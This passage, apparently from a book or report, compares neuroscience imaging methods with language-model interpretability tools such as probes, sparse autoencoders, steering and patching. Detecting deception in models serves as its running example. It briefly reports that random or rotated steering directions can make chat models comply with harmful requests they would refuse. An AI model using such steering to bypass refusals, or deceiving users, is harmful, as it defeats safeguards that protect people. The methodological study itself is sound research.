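New volunteers and scanner time are expensive, but a researcher can often produce thousands of new texts in an afternoon. With that many texts, a study can detect small differences even after Bonferroni's correction. Suppose a feature's average activity differs between honest and deceptive answers by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 20 answers of each kind, the difference is about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. With 2,000 of each, it is 6.3 standard errors, which is enough to pass a correction for 131,072 features.

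More data will not fix a bad comparison. If the deceptive answers are also longer than the honest ones, a feature that responds to length can be mistaken for one that responds to deception, however large the sample. With enough texts, almost every feature will differ significantly between any two collections, so the size of the difference matters more than its p-value. When data are easy to generate, researchers can also run a study ten times and publish the best attempt, which is a reason to register the plan in advance.

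Running the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the property, can catch errors that more data would only reinforce. Randomising every weight tests whether the result depends on training. Randomising only some layers tests whether those layers contribute, and using an early checkpoint shows what the model could do before it finished learning. Shuffling the labels on the texts tests whether the method finds patterns in noise, and control tasks for probes have a similar purpose. Several of these tests take little computing time and don't require retraining the model.

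A fully random network lacks everything that training provides, including grammar and any knowledge of what a lie is. If a deception probe works on a trained model and fails on a random one, the trained model has learned something relevant, but that may be only how to recognise the topic. It might also have learned to recognise something that accompanies deception in the test set, such as a formal tone, which a random network would be worse at detecting.

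To test a state claim about deception, researchers need a null model that understands deception as well as the original does and attributes it correctly to characters, but does not deceive anyone. They can approximate this by having an honest model summarise detective novels, provided they can check the summaries. They have no such check for fear or resentment. There is no trained language model that understands fear and that everyone agrees is not afraid, whereas everyone agreed that the salmon felt nothing about the photographs.

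## What recording every unit of a network changes

Many errors in brain imaging come from a noisy, indirect signal and too few volunteers. Language models have neither problem. A researcher can read every number a model computes, get the same numbers by feeding it the same text again, and look up the strength of every connection. But complete recordings still need interpreting. In 2017, two researchers tested how well neuroscientists' standard methods interpret such recordings by applying them to a computer chip.

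### A slow signal from the blood

The fMRI signal depends on oxygen in the blood, because haemoglobin weakens the signal once it has given up its oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, but blood flow rises by two to four times as much in percentage terms, so the blood ends up with more oxygen and the signal rises. The rise peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire, although neurons exchange signals within milliseconds. The signal also combines the activity of many neurons, because even a voxel 2.4 mm wide can hold several hundred thousand of them.

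If blood flow rises too little, the BOLD signal can fall while neurons are working harder. In a standard model, a 23 per cent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 per cent rise in flow lowers the signal by 1.3 per cent. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens. They scanned 40 people doing arithmetic or recalling events from their lives, and estimated blood flow and oxygen use separately from the BOLD signal. In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use appeared to move in the opposite direction to the signal. During arithmetic, this applied to 31 per cent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 per cent of those where it fell.

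*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, by researchers in Hamburg and Berkeley, reanalysed the data from Epp's team. Epp's team had taken the direction of change from the group average without testing whether that average differed from zero. In 77 per cent of the voxels, it didn't differ reliably. Counting only reliable changes, oxygen use rose in 26 per cent of the voxels where the signal rose and fell in 0.4 per cent. Where the signal fell, oxygen use rose in 14.6 per cent of voxels and fell in 1.7 per cent. One reviewer objected that the 77 per cent may include voxels where oxygen use stayed the same, in which case the blood signal would still be misleading. Most reverse inferences start from a rise in the signal, and the evidence that such a rise reflects neural activity is fairly good, but a fall is much harder to interpret.

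### Repeat scans and small samples

If volunteers do the same fear task twice, a few weeks apart, the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in their brain activity comes from stable differences between people, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* sets out the usual guidelines, which rate a value below 0.4 as poor and one of at least 0.75 as excellent. Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 task fMRI experiments and found an average of 0.397. In their own analysis of 11 common tasks, the values in regions chosen beforehand ranged from 0.07 to 0.49.

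A region can have low reliability and still respond to the task. If the fear task raises amygdala activity by about the same amount in everyone, the group result will replicate well even though the small differences between people are mostly noise. So a researcher may be able to tell that the task activates the amygdala, but not which volunteer was most afraid.

Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker than they are. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the scan has a reliability of 0.4 and a good cognitive test has a reliability of 0.9, that factor is 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.18.

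The true correlations also seem to be small. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three collections of scans from about 50,000 people to test how strongly brain measures relate to traits such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. Most of the measures described brain structure or activity at rest, but activity during tasks gave correlations of a similar size. In the sample they studied most closely, the median correlation was 0.01. The largest that replicated in new data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people.

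To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at p < 0.05, a study needs roughly (2.8 / r)² people. The strongest 1 per cent of the associations Marek and colleagues measured had correlations above 0.06. For r = 0.06, the formula gives about 2,200 people, which matches the figure they report. Correcting for the number of tests raises it to 9,500. The median study in a large public archive of brain scans had 23 people. In samples of 25, chance can move a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same relationship. With fewer than 500 people, only about 5 per cent of significant results were significant again in a second sample of the same size.

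These figures apply to differences between people. Marek and colleagues say that small samples are often enough to map what a task does to the brain, or to study one person repeatedly. In a reply titled *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argued that studies combining signals from many regions can replicate with fewer people. Marek's team had found stronger correlations with such methods, up to 0.39, but still recommended samples in the thousands.

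The altruistic punishment study relied partly on a comparison between eleven men, in which those with more striatal activity spent more on punishing. With so few men, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, in one study out of 20.

### What a network offers

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. Olah was writing mainly about image classifiers, but most of the list also applies to language models.

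| | Task fMRI | Language model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | One value per voxel, averaged over very many neurons | A separate value for every unit |
| Timing | A blood response lasting several seconds | Values at every layer for every token |
| Repeating a measurement | Volunteers move, tire and learn | The same text gives the same values |
| Amount of data | A few hours per volunteer | Millions of texts |
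| Connections | Mostly unknown | Every weight is available |
| Past experience | Mostly unknown | The full training text, for a few models |
| Other laboratories | Usually study different brains | Can download the same network |

Olah also mentions that researchers can switch units off or force them on. They can also build an image from scratch, starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron detects more than an ear or a patch of fur. Building an input this way is harder with text, because nobody can turn one word gradually into another.

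Researchers can, however, edit a text one word at a time. In the detective novel from the first section, they could swap only the butler and the inspector, so that the inspector lies to the butler. A feature that tracks which character is lying should respond differently to the two versions. A volunteer who read both would remember the first version while reading the second, but a model processes each text without any memory of the other.

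Researchers can use a model's training text to find where a behaviour came from. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic's researchers confirmed their suspicion about the cause by searching the training data. Most companies keep this text private, including many that release their models' weights. EleutherAI published the training text for its Pythia models, along with many checkpoints saved during training, so outsiders can check when a feature appeared and what text the model had been trained on by then.

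Exact measurements can seem more reliable than they are. Running a model twice on the same text gives an intraclass correlation of 1, apart from tiny rounding differences, but this only shows that the computation is repeatable. Rewording the question or asking it later in a conversation is more like retesting a person after a few weeks. If a "fear" feature is active for one wording and inactive for another with the same meaning, it is an unreliable measure of fear.

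A study that uses 100,000 texts and one model has a sample size of one for claims about language models in general. It still has a lot of data about that model, much like a study that scans one person for hundreds of hours, so it can support precise claims about the model it tested.

### Why access may not be enough

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, accept that networks are far more accessible than brains. They argue that the two fields nevertheless have the same problems, because the hard part is explaining what the recorded parts do. They ask for an explanation at four levels:

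1. What task the system performs, defined exactly.
2. Which steps it takes to perform the task.
3. Which basic operations carry out those steps.
4. Which parts of the network or brain implement those operations.

Full access gives researchers data for the fourth level, but they still have to work out the other three. Vilas and colleagues use the recall of facts as their example. A researcher may find units that affect whether a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This doesn't explain how the model recalls the fact, because it doesn't specify what those units do, and a wrong guess can lead to failed attempts to edit the fact. Similarly, finding a deception feature doesn't explain how a model deceives if the researcher hasn't defined deception or traced how the feature contributes to an answer.

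Some neuroscientists hoped that a similarly complete record, a map of all the brain's connections, would reveal how the brain produces thought. Vilas and colleagues quote a judgment that these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because brain circuits rarely correspond one-to-one with mental functions. They recommend testing a method on a system whose design is already known, to see whether the method would expose a wrong explanation.

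### Recording a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a test like this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected, so the chip could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three kinds of behaviour.

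Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers that it keeps in small stores called registers. The circuits that add numbers are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Because the researchers knew all this beforehand, they could check whether their results were right, though Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* called the experiments "rigged" for the same reason.

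In an experiment equivalent to studying brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. The 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needed while starting up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". That label would come from the task, as it did for the "working memory" regions, and testing a fourth game could easily prove it wrong.

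Next, Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that prefer certain images. They found a few with strong preferences, but none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as the picture did. A feature that tracks deception in a set of test answers may be connected to deception just as indirectly.

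Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors in a microprocessor to imitate fMRI and electrode recordings. The averages had rhythms that varied by region and looked surprisingly like brain signals. Neuroscientists often treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute or communicate, but on the chip they were side effects of the computation. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, although large groups were strongly coordinated. Real neurons show the same pattern, so it reveals little on its own about what a system is doing.

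Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality to the averaged signals to work out which parts of the chip influence which. This method tests whether adding one region's past activity improves a prediction of another region's activity based on that second region's own past. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Researchers can tell the correct results from the errors only because they know the chip's design.

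They also searched the recordings for a few patterns that, added together in varying amounts, would reproduce the activity of all the transistors. A sparse autoencoder uses a similar sum, with many more patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Some closely matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

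An analysis of the wiring in one part of the chip sorted the transistors into several "types". Some of the groups corresponded to different roles, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected how the designers had connected them.

### What the chip study shows about networks

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a chip in many ways. Neurons are noisy and far more varied than transistors, and a brain can often compensate for damage that would stop a chip. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain can be described as a hierarchy of modules. A method that worked on the chip therefore might not work on a brain, but none of this gives a reason to expect a method that failed on the chip to do better on a brain.

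Jonas and Kording also made limited use of their access to the chip. The chip only started three games, and each game needed many operations at once. They write that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. They could also have searched for an adder if they had started with the theory that the chip contained one. So the study is evidence that a complete recording is not enough, but it isn't evidence against using the same access for better experiments. The wiring diagram, for example, explained little by itself but made the simulation possible.

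A language model is more like a brain than the chip is, because its circuits come from training rather than a designer. This also means that nobody has a design to check an interpretation against. The model is also vastly larger than the chip. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah told neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand brains either. The attendee agreed, but left open whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

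### Concepts that share units

On the chip, each transistor at least belongs to a known circuit. A network's units are harder to interpret because it can store more concepts than it has units, with each concept spread across many units and each unit contributing to many concepts. This is called superposition. A layer with two units and three features shows how it works. Give the features these directions, which are 120 degrees apart:

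- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and both units are at zero, so a perfect recording of the units would look the same as if no feature were active.

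Real layers have thousands of units, so the overlaps are smaller. In a layer with 4,096 units, two random directions overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. With k other features active at full strength, the interference is typically about √(k / 4,096). For 30 features that is 0.09, which is negligible. For 300 it is 0.27, and among a million inactive features about 110 would by chance read at least as strongly as an active one. Trained networks can arrange their features to interfere less than random directions do, and autoencoders use more refined readings. But superposition works well only when few features are active at once, and an inactive feature can read above zero even without measurement noise.

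A voxel also mixes signals, but it does so by averaging over neurons, which destroys information that no later analysis can recover. A researcher studying a network has all the information the network uses, but still has to work out how to separate the signals. Even with access to every neuron, researchers can choose the wrong units to study. Vilas and colleagues point out that some had assumed single neurons were the right units, and that later work on superposition suggested looking at directions instead.

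### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for separating the features, but they lose part of the activations, and the loss is larger than the share of variance explained suggests. The autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. At 65 per cent, the missing part is typically √0.35, or 59 per cent, as long as the activation, with both measured from the average activation. Anthropic's 2026 tools for describing activations in sentences explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, so the missing part is typically 45 to 63 per cent as long as the original.

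Variance is also a poor guide to which features are missing. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes about 900 times less variance than an equally strong one that is active on one token in ten, so an autoencoder can ignore it with almost no increase in its reconstruction error. This probably helps explain why most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial activations recovered few features except common ones. Leaving out the part that an autoencoder misses also made GPT-4's predictions much worse in the test that Sharkey and colleagues cite.

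Even if no deception feature is active, the model may represent deception in the part of its activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A probe avoids this gap because it reads the original activations, but it finds only the property researchers trained it to detect.

### Who can look inside

All these advantages depend on having the network's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so most outside researchers can send text to those models and read the answers but can't record activations. They can study open models such as Llama and Qwen, but a feature found in one model may not exist in another.

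Outsiders can sometimes check brain imaging results more easily than results about language models. Epp and colleagues published their scans and code, and within months another team used them to challenge the main result. Anthropic's published studies of features in Claude describe the methods in detail, but an outsider who doubts a feature's label can't check when the feature is active on new texts.

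## From decodable information to information the system uses

Activity in a single brain region is rarely selective enough to support a reverse inference, so neuroscientists began looking for patterns across many voxels. A computer can often learn to identify what a volunteer is seeing or doing from such a pattern, much as a probe learns to distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones using a language model's activations. In both cases, the information may be present without the system using it. The most direct test is to change the activity and see what happens, which is difficult in people and easy in a language model. However, researchers can misread the result of an intervention too.

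### Pattern decoding as a cure

A newspaper article in 2007 claimed that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, because it activated their insula. Poldrack, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, gives this as an example of informal reverse inference and proposes statistical prediction as the alternative. Researchers measure how well a whole pattern of activity predicts what a person is doing, usually in three steps:

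1. Scan volunteers during two tasks and record the activity of every voxel in a region.
2. Train a linear classifier on some of the scans. It learns a weight for each voxel, multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses one task if the total is above a cut-off and the other if it is below.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining scans. If it does better than guessing, the region's activity contains information that distinguishes the tasks.

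A linear probe does the same calculation on a model's activations.

In 2009 Poldrack and two colleagues trained classifiers on some people and tested them on others. The classifiers correctly identified which of eight tasks a person was doing in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent by guessing. Patterns of activity can also be more selective than activity in a single region. In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained a classifier that identified painful heat and harmless warmth correctly 93 per cent of the time each. This gives a Bayes factor of about 13, compared with roughly 3 for activity in the dACC. But the classifier's figure comes from comparing pain only with warmth, not with alternatives such as fear.

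The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argued that decoding solves the problem of reverse inference, because the classifier learns from scans in the same experiment and researchers don't have to rely on other studies to say what a region does. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, replies that decoding solves the problem only for *predictive* reverse inference, which treats activity as a sign that a process is at work, as a doctor treats a marker in the blood as a sign of disease. In *functional* reverse inference, researchers also conclude that the activity carries out the process. For example, a pattern that reliably accompanied lying might come from the effort of keeping a straight face. It would still be useful to a court, but it wouldn't show how the brain produces a lie.

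### What a classifier can exploit

Many neuroscientists have assumed that if they can decode information from a pattern of activity, the pattern probably represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They use "represents" to mean that the pattern carries the information and the brain uses it.

Research on visual motion shows how decoding can mislead. Most cells in a visual area called V5 respond to a particular direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. A researcher who relied on decoding might conclude that V1 is the more specialised area for motion, because in one study a classifier was right 86 per cent of the time using V1 and 65 per cent using V5. The scans of V1 seem to contain a slight overall bias related to direction,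 which a classifier can detect. Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that an area doesn't represent it. In monkeys, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers using fMRI scans of the same areas could not identify the face.

Neuroscientists had already rejected non-linear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not. They considered linear classifiers safer because a neuron could plausibly add up weighted inputs in a similar way. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, since they can find almost any combination of voxels that separates two conditions. Suppose region A's activity is a signal plus some noise, and region B's activity is half of the same noise and no signal. Subtracting twice B's activity from A's leaves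 only the signal. The best classifier therefore gives B twice as much weight as A, although B's activity alone contains no information about the signal. Weiskopf cites a similar case to warn against treating a map of the weights as a map of where the brain does the processing.

Decodable information is also widespread in the brain. In Poldrack's 2009 study, activity in each of dozens of regions was enough to identify the task 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions another study that decoded signals related to reward and punishment from 30 per cent of voxels. Activity in some regions may differ between tasks only because, for example, the tasks require different hand movements.

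Decoding can also bring back the problem of one region having many functions. André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from activity in the parietal lobe whether people were moving their eyes left or right, and it was correct about 70 per cent of the time. They then applied it unchanged to people doing arithmetic, treating "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It was correct about 55 per cent of the time overall, 61 per cent for addition and 49 per cent for subtraction. If the result is reliable, the same pattern may indicate an eye movement, an addition, or some more abstract process that both involve.

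Connecting the pattern to behaviour strengthens the inference. Mark Williams and colleagues found that two visual areas contained information about the shapes people were judging. In one of them, the information was present only when people answered correctly, which suggests that they relied on that area. Ritchie and colleagues want a closer connection, in which a psychological theory predicts behaviour from how the patterns are arranged. In some experiments, people responded faster when a pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. This is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation, because another area could be driving both the pattern and the response.

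Researchers still make the inference that Ritchie and colleagues criticised. *Dynamic Neural Deactivation Bridges Direct and Competitive Inhibition Processes*, a 2025 fMRI paper, treats above-chance decoding of two conditions as demonstrating "condition-specific neural coding".

### Control tasks for probes

Language model researchers had the same argument about probes. A probe may score well because the model represents a property or because the probe has learned to work out the property from simpler information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the second possibility and applied it to part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model.

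The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might always get tag 12 and "ran" tag 40. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

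The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its "selectivity", which is a different quantity from the selectivity that a Bayes factor measures. Comparing probes' selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher in the second layer, at 31.4 points.

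Critics doubted that random tags make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it has the same tag in every sentence. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the worst of those tested, but other evidence suggested that it added the least knowledge of its own.

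Even a perfect control task would show only that the information is in the activations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. They conclude that researchers have to intervene to find out whether a system uses the information.

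### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) deleted a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (2, 1), and the probe reads the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the new reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction.

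The team did this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right before | Words right after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
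| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily tell whether a word started a phrase, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting the 264 directions that carried information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT's predictions at this layer depend on something in those directions. Deleting grammatical relations cut accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent, but removing 738 random directions from the layer's 768 dimensions did nearly as much damage, so the fall alone is not strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

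Deleting one property may also delete others that often accompany it. To check, the team gave the correct part of speech back to the model as an extra input and retrained only the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent. In the same test for grammatical relations, it recovered to only 74 per cent, so deleting them had probably removed other useful information as well.

The finding about phrases is limited because BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When the team hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer relied on them in the last. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is too few to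 estimate a correlation well.

These methods date from work on small models, but researchers still apply the lesson. They now usually treat a probe's accuracy as a first step, then intervene on the direction it found to test whether the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers did this with directions for desperation and calm in Claude.

### Interventions in people and in models

Neuroscientists can occasionally intervene on a human brain, but with much less control.

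| | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove activity | Damage from disease, injury or surgery | *Ablation*: set a unit to zero or delete a direction |
| Add activity | Electrical stimulation, often through electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy | *Steering*: add a direction |
| Swap activity | No equivalent | *Patching*: copy activations from one run into another |

Brain damage rarely follows the borders of a region, and the rest of the brain may adapt over the following years. Cases of brain damage can still be evidence against the label given to a region. For example, S.M. and two other patients panicked without an amygdala.

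Stimulation can do the same. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through the part of the cingulate cortex that featured in the argument about pain. Both patients described feeling that a challenge was coming and being determined to get through it. Few people would have predicted this from the label "pain". But the current also spreads to connected regions, and surgeons place the electrodes for medical reasons.

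In patching, a researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin", but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component's activations carried information that affected the answer.

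The same text always gives the same activations, so the researcher can attribute any difference in the model's probabilities to the intervention. Experiments on people do not allow such an exact comparison.

### What a successful intervention shows

Millière and Buckner set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, it must affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to represent the thing wrongly. A probe tests the first condition, and an intervention can test the second.

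Suppose a researcher uses a probe for deception to find a direction, adds it to a model's activations, and sees the share of answers with false statements rise from 5 to 30 per cent. The experiment shows that adding this direction, by this amount and in these conversations, makes false statements more common. It doesn't show that the direction represents deception, because one direction can have many effects. The direction might make the model write as if it were telling a story, or interfere with its recall of facts. It might also represent deception only as a topic, so that adding it makes the model write more about people who lie and include the false things they say.

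A researcher can test these rival labels against each other because they lead to different predictions. If the direction encourages storytelling, steering with it should also add invented characters when the model writes a recipe. If it damages recall, the model should make mistakes at random, including when misleading someone would serve no purpose. If it promotes deception, most of the false statements should serve some purpose, and the model should still answer correctly when lying gains nothing. The researcher should also steer with directions built for the rival labels. If a "fiction" direction increases false statements just as much, the original result gives little reason to prefer the label "deception".

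Predictions that something will not change are especially useful. Adding a deception direction shouldn't make the model worse at arithmetic or change the language it answers in. If it does, the direction may simply be disrupting the computation, and a disrupted model can easily produce false statements.

The average effect of steering can also hide a lot of variation between inputs. Researchers often steer a model with the difference between its activations on two sets of examples, which can also serve as a simple probe. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which such directions pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. In its own experiments, the direction had the opposite of the intended effect at most layers on three of four tasks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds steering more reliable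 when the differences between paired examples all point roughly the same way and the two groups of activations overlap little. So a direction that separates two sets of texts fairly well on average may still be a poor way to control the model. Researchers should therefore report how many individual answers moved as predicted.

### Random directions also change behaviour

Intervening with random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. If random directions raised false statements from 5 to 25 per cent in the imaginary deception experiment, most of the rise to 30 per cent under the deception direction would come from the disturbance rather than from what that direction represents.

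Elazar and colleagues' table shows that deleting enough random directions can ruin a model's predictions. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding random directions to chat models' activations sometimes made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. A researcher who saw the same change after adding a direction labeled "recklessness" might have taken it to confirm the label.

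Superposition helps explain this. A random direction overlaps slightly with nearly every feature, so a random push disturbs nearly all of them at once. In a layer with 4,096 units, a push of length 64 changes a typical feature's reading by about 1, up or down. The push can also move the activations into a range that the later layers did not receive in training.

The random directions have to be the same size as the real one, since a larger push usually has a larger effect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which studies how models keep track of probabilities, matches the size separately at each position in the text. The test needs more than one random direction, because a second might have a larger effect than the first. With 100, a researcher can count how many do at least as well as the real direction, as in the test with random networks.

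Even a comparison with a random direction may be too easy to pass, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the same deceptive and honest answers, build a direction from the shuffled groups, and scale it to the same size as the original direction. This direction reflects how the activations normally vary but not the difference between deception and honesty.

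Partly random interventions can also have surprisingly specific effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls whether models refuse requests by rotating their activations within a plane defined by two directions. When the researchers kept the refusal direction and replaced the other with a random one, most models became harder to control. But Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to steer, and a small Llama model still responded clearly, though at different angles. The second direction therefore mattered less in some models than in others, which the original experiment could not have shown.

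### When an intervention misleads

An ablation can fail to change the output even though the model was using the part removed. Suppose a model deceives a user whenever either of two components, A or B, is active, and both are. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is enough to cause the deception, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and removing a pair won't be enough if three or more active components can each cause the deception.

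*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found backup pathways of this kind in language models and called the result the "hydra effect". Some backups become active only after an ablation, when later layers partly compensate for what an earlier one no longer provides. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use what was removed, just as a grey voxel is weak evidence that a region was inactive.

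Patching can go wrong in the opposite way. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using. A layer with two units is enough to show how:

- Unit 1 is +1 for France and −1 for Germany, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- Unit 2 is 0 for both countries, but the network would answer "Paris" if it were 1.

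The activations are (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Germany. Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, in which both units rise together. The French activations lie further along this diagonal than the German ones. Closing that gap adds 1 to each unit of the German activations, which become (0, 1). Unit 2 is now active, and the model answers "Paris".

In normal use, unit 2 never varies, so the diagonal direction plays no part in how the model tells the countries apart. The experiment seems to show that this direction carries the country to the output. That is because the direction predicts the country through unit 1, and changing it changes the answer through unit 2. The researcher can discover the error by copying over both units completely. This gives (1, 0), so unit 2 stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. Another warning sign is that no ordinary text produces the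 activations (0, 1).

### Several explanations of one network

In causal abstraction, researchers test a whole proposed algorithm instead of a single direction. They match each step of the algorithm to part of the network, swap activations between runs, and check whether the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm passes perfectly if every swap has the predicted effect.

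More than one algorithm can pass a test of whether its steps match a network's activations. For example, suppose a tiny network answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check whether the first is on without the second, then whether the second is on without the first. These procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer, and the network's activations may contain matches for the steps of both.

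The Dead Salmons paper reports that Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, all of which passed the usual causal tests. They found such explanations even for random networks. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed the same year that causal abstraction can succeed on random networks if researchers may use an arbitrarily complicated rule to match the algorithm's steps to the activations. A complicated enough rule can perform the algorithm's computation itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's more powerful probe could memorise random tags.

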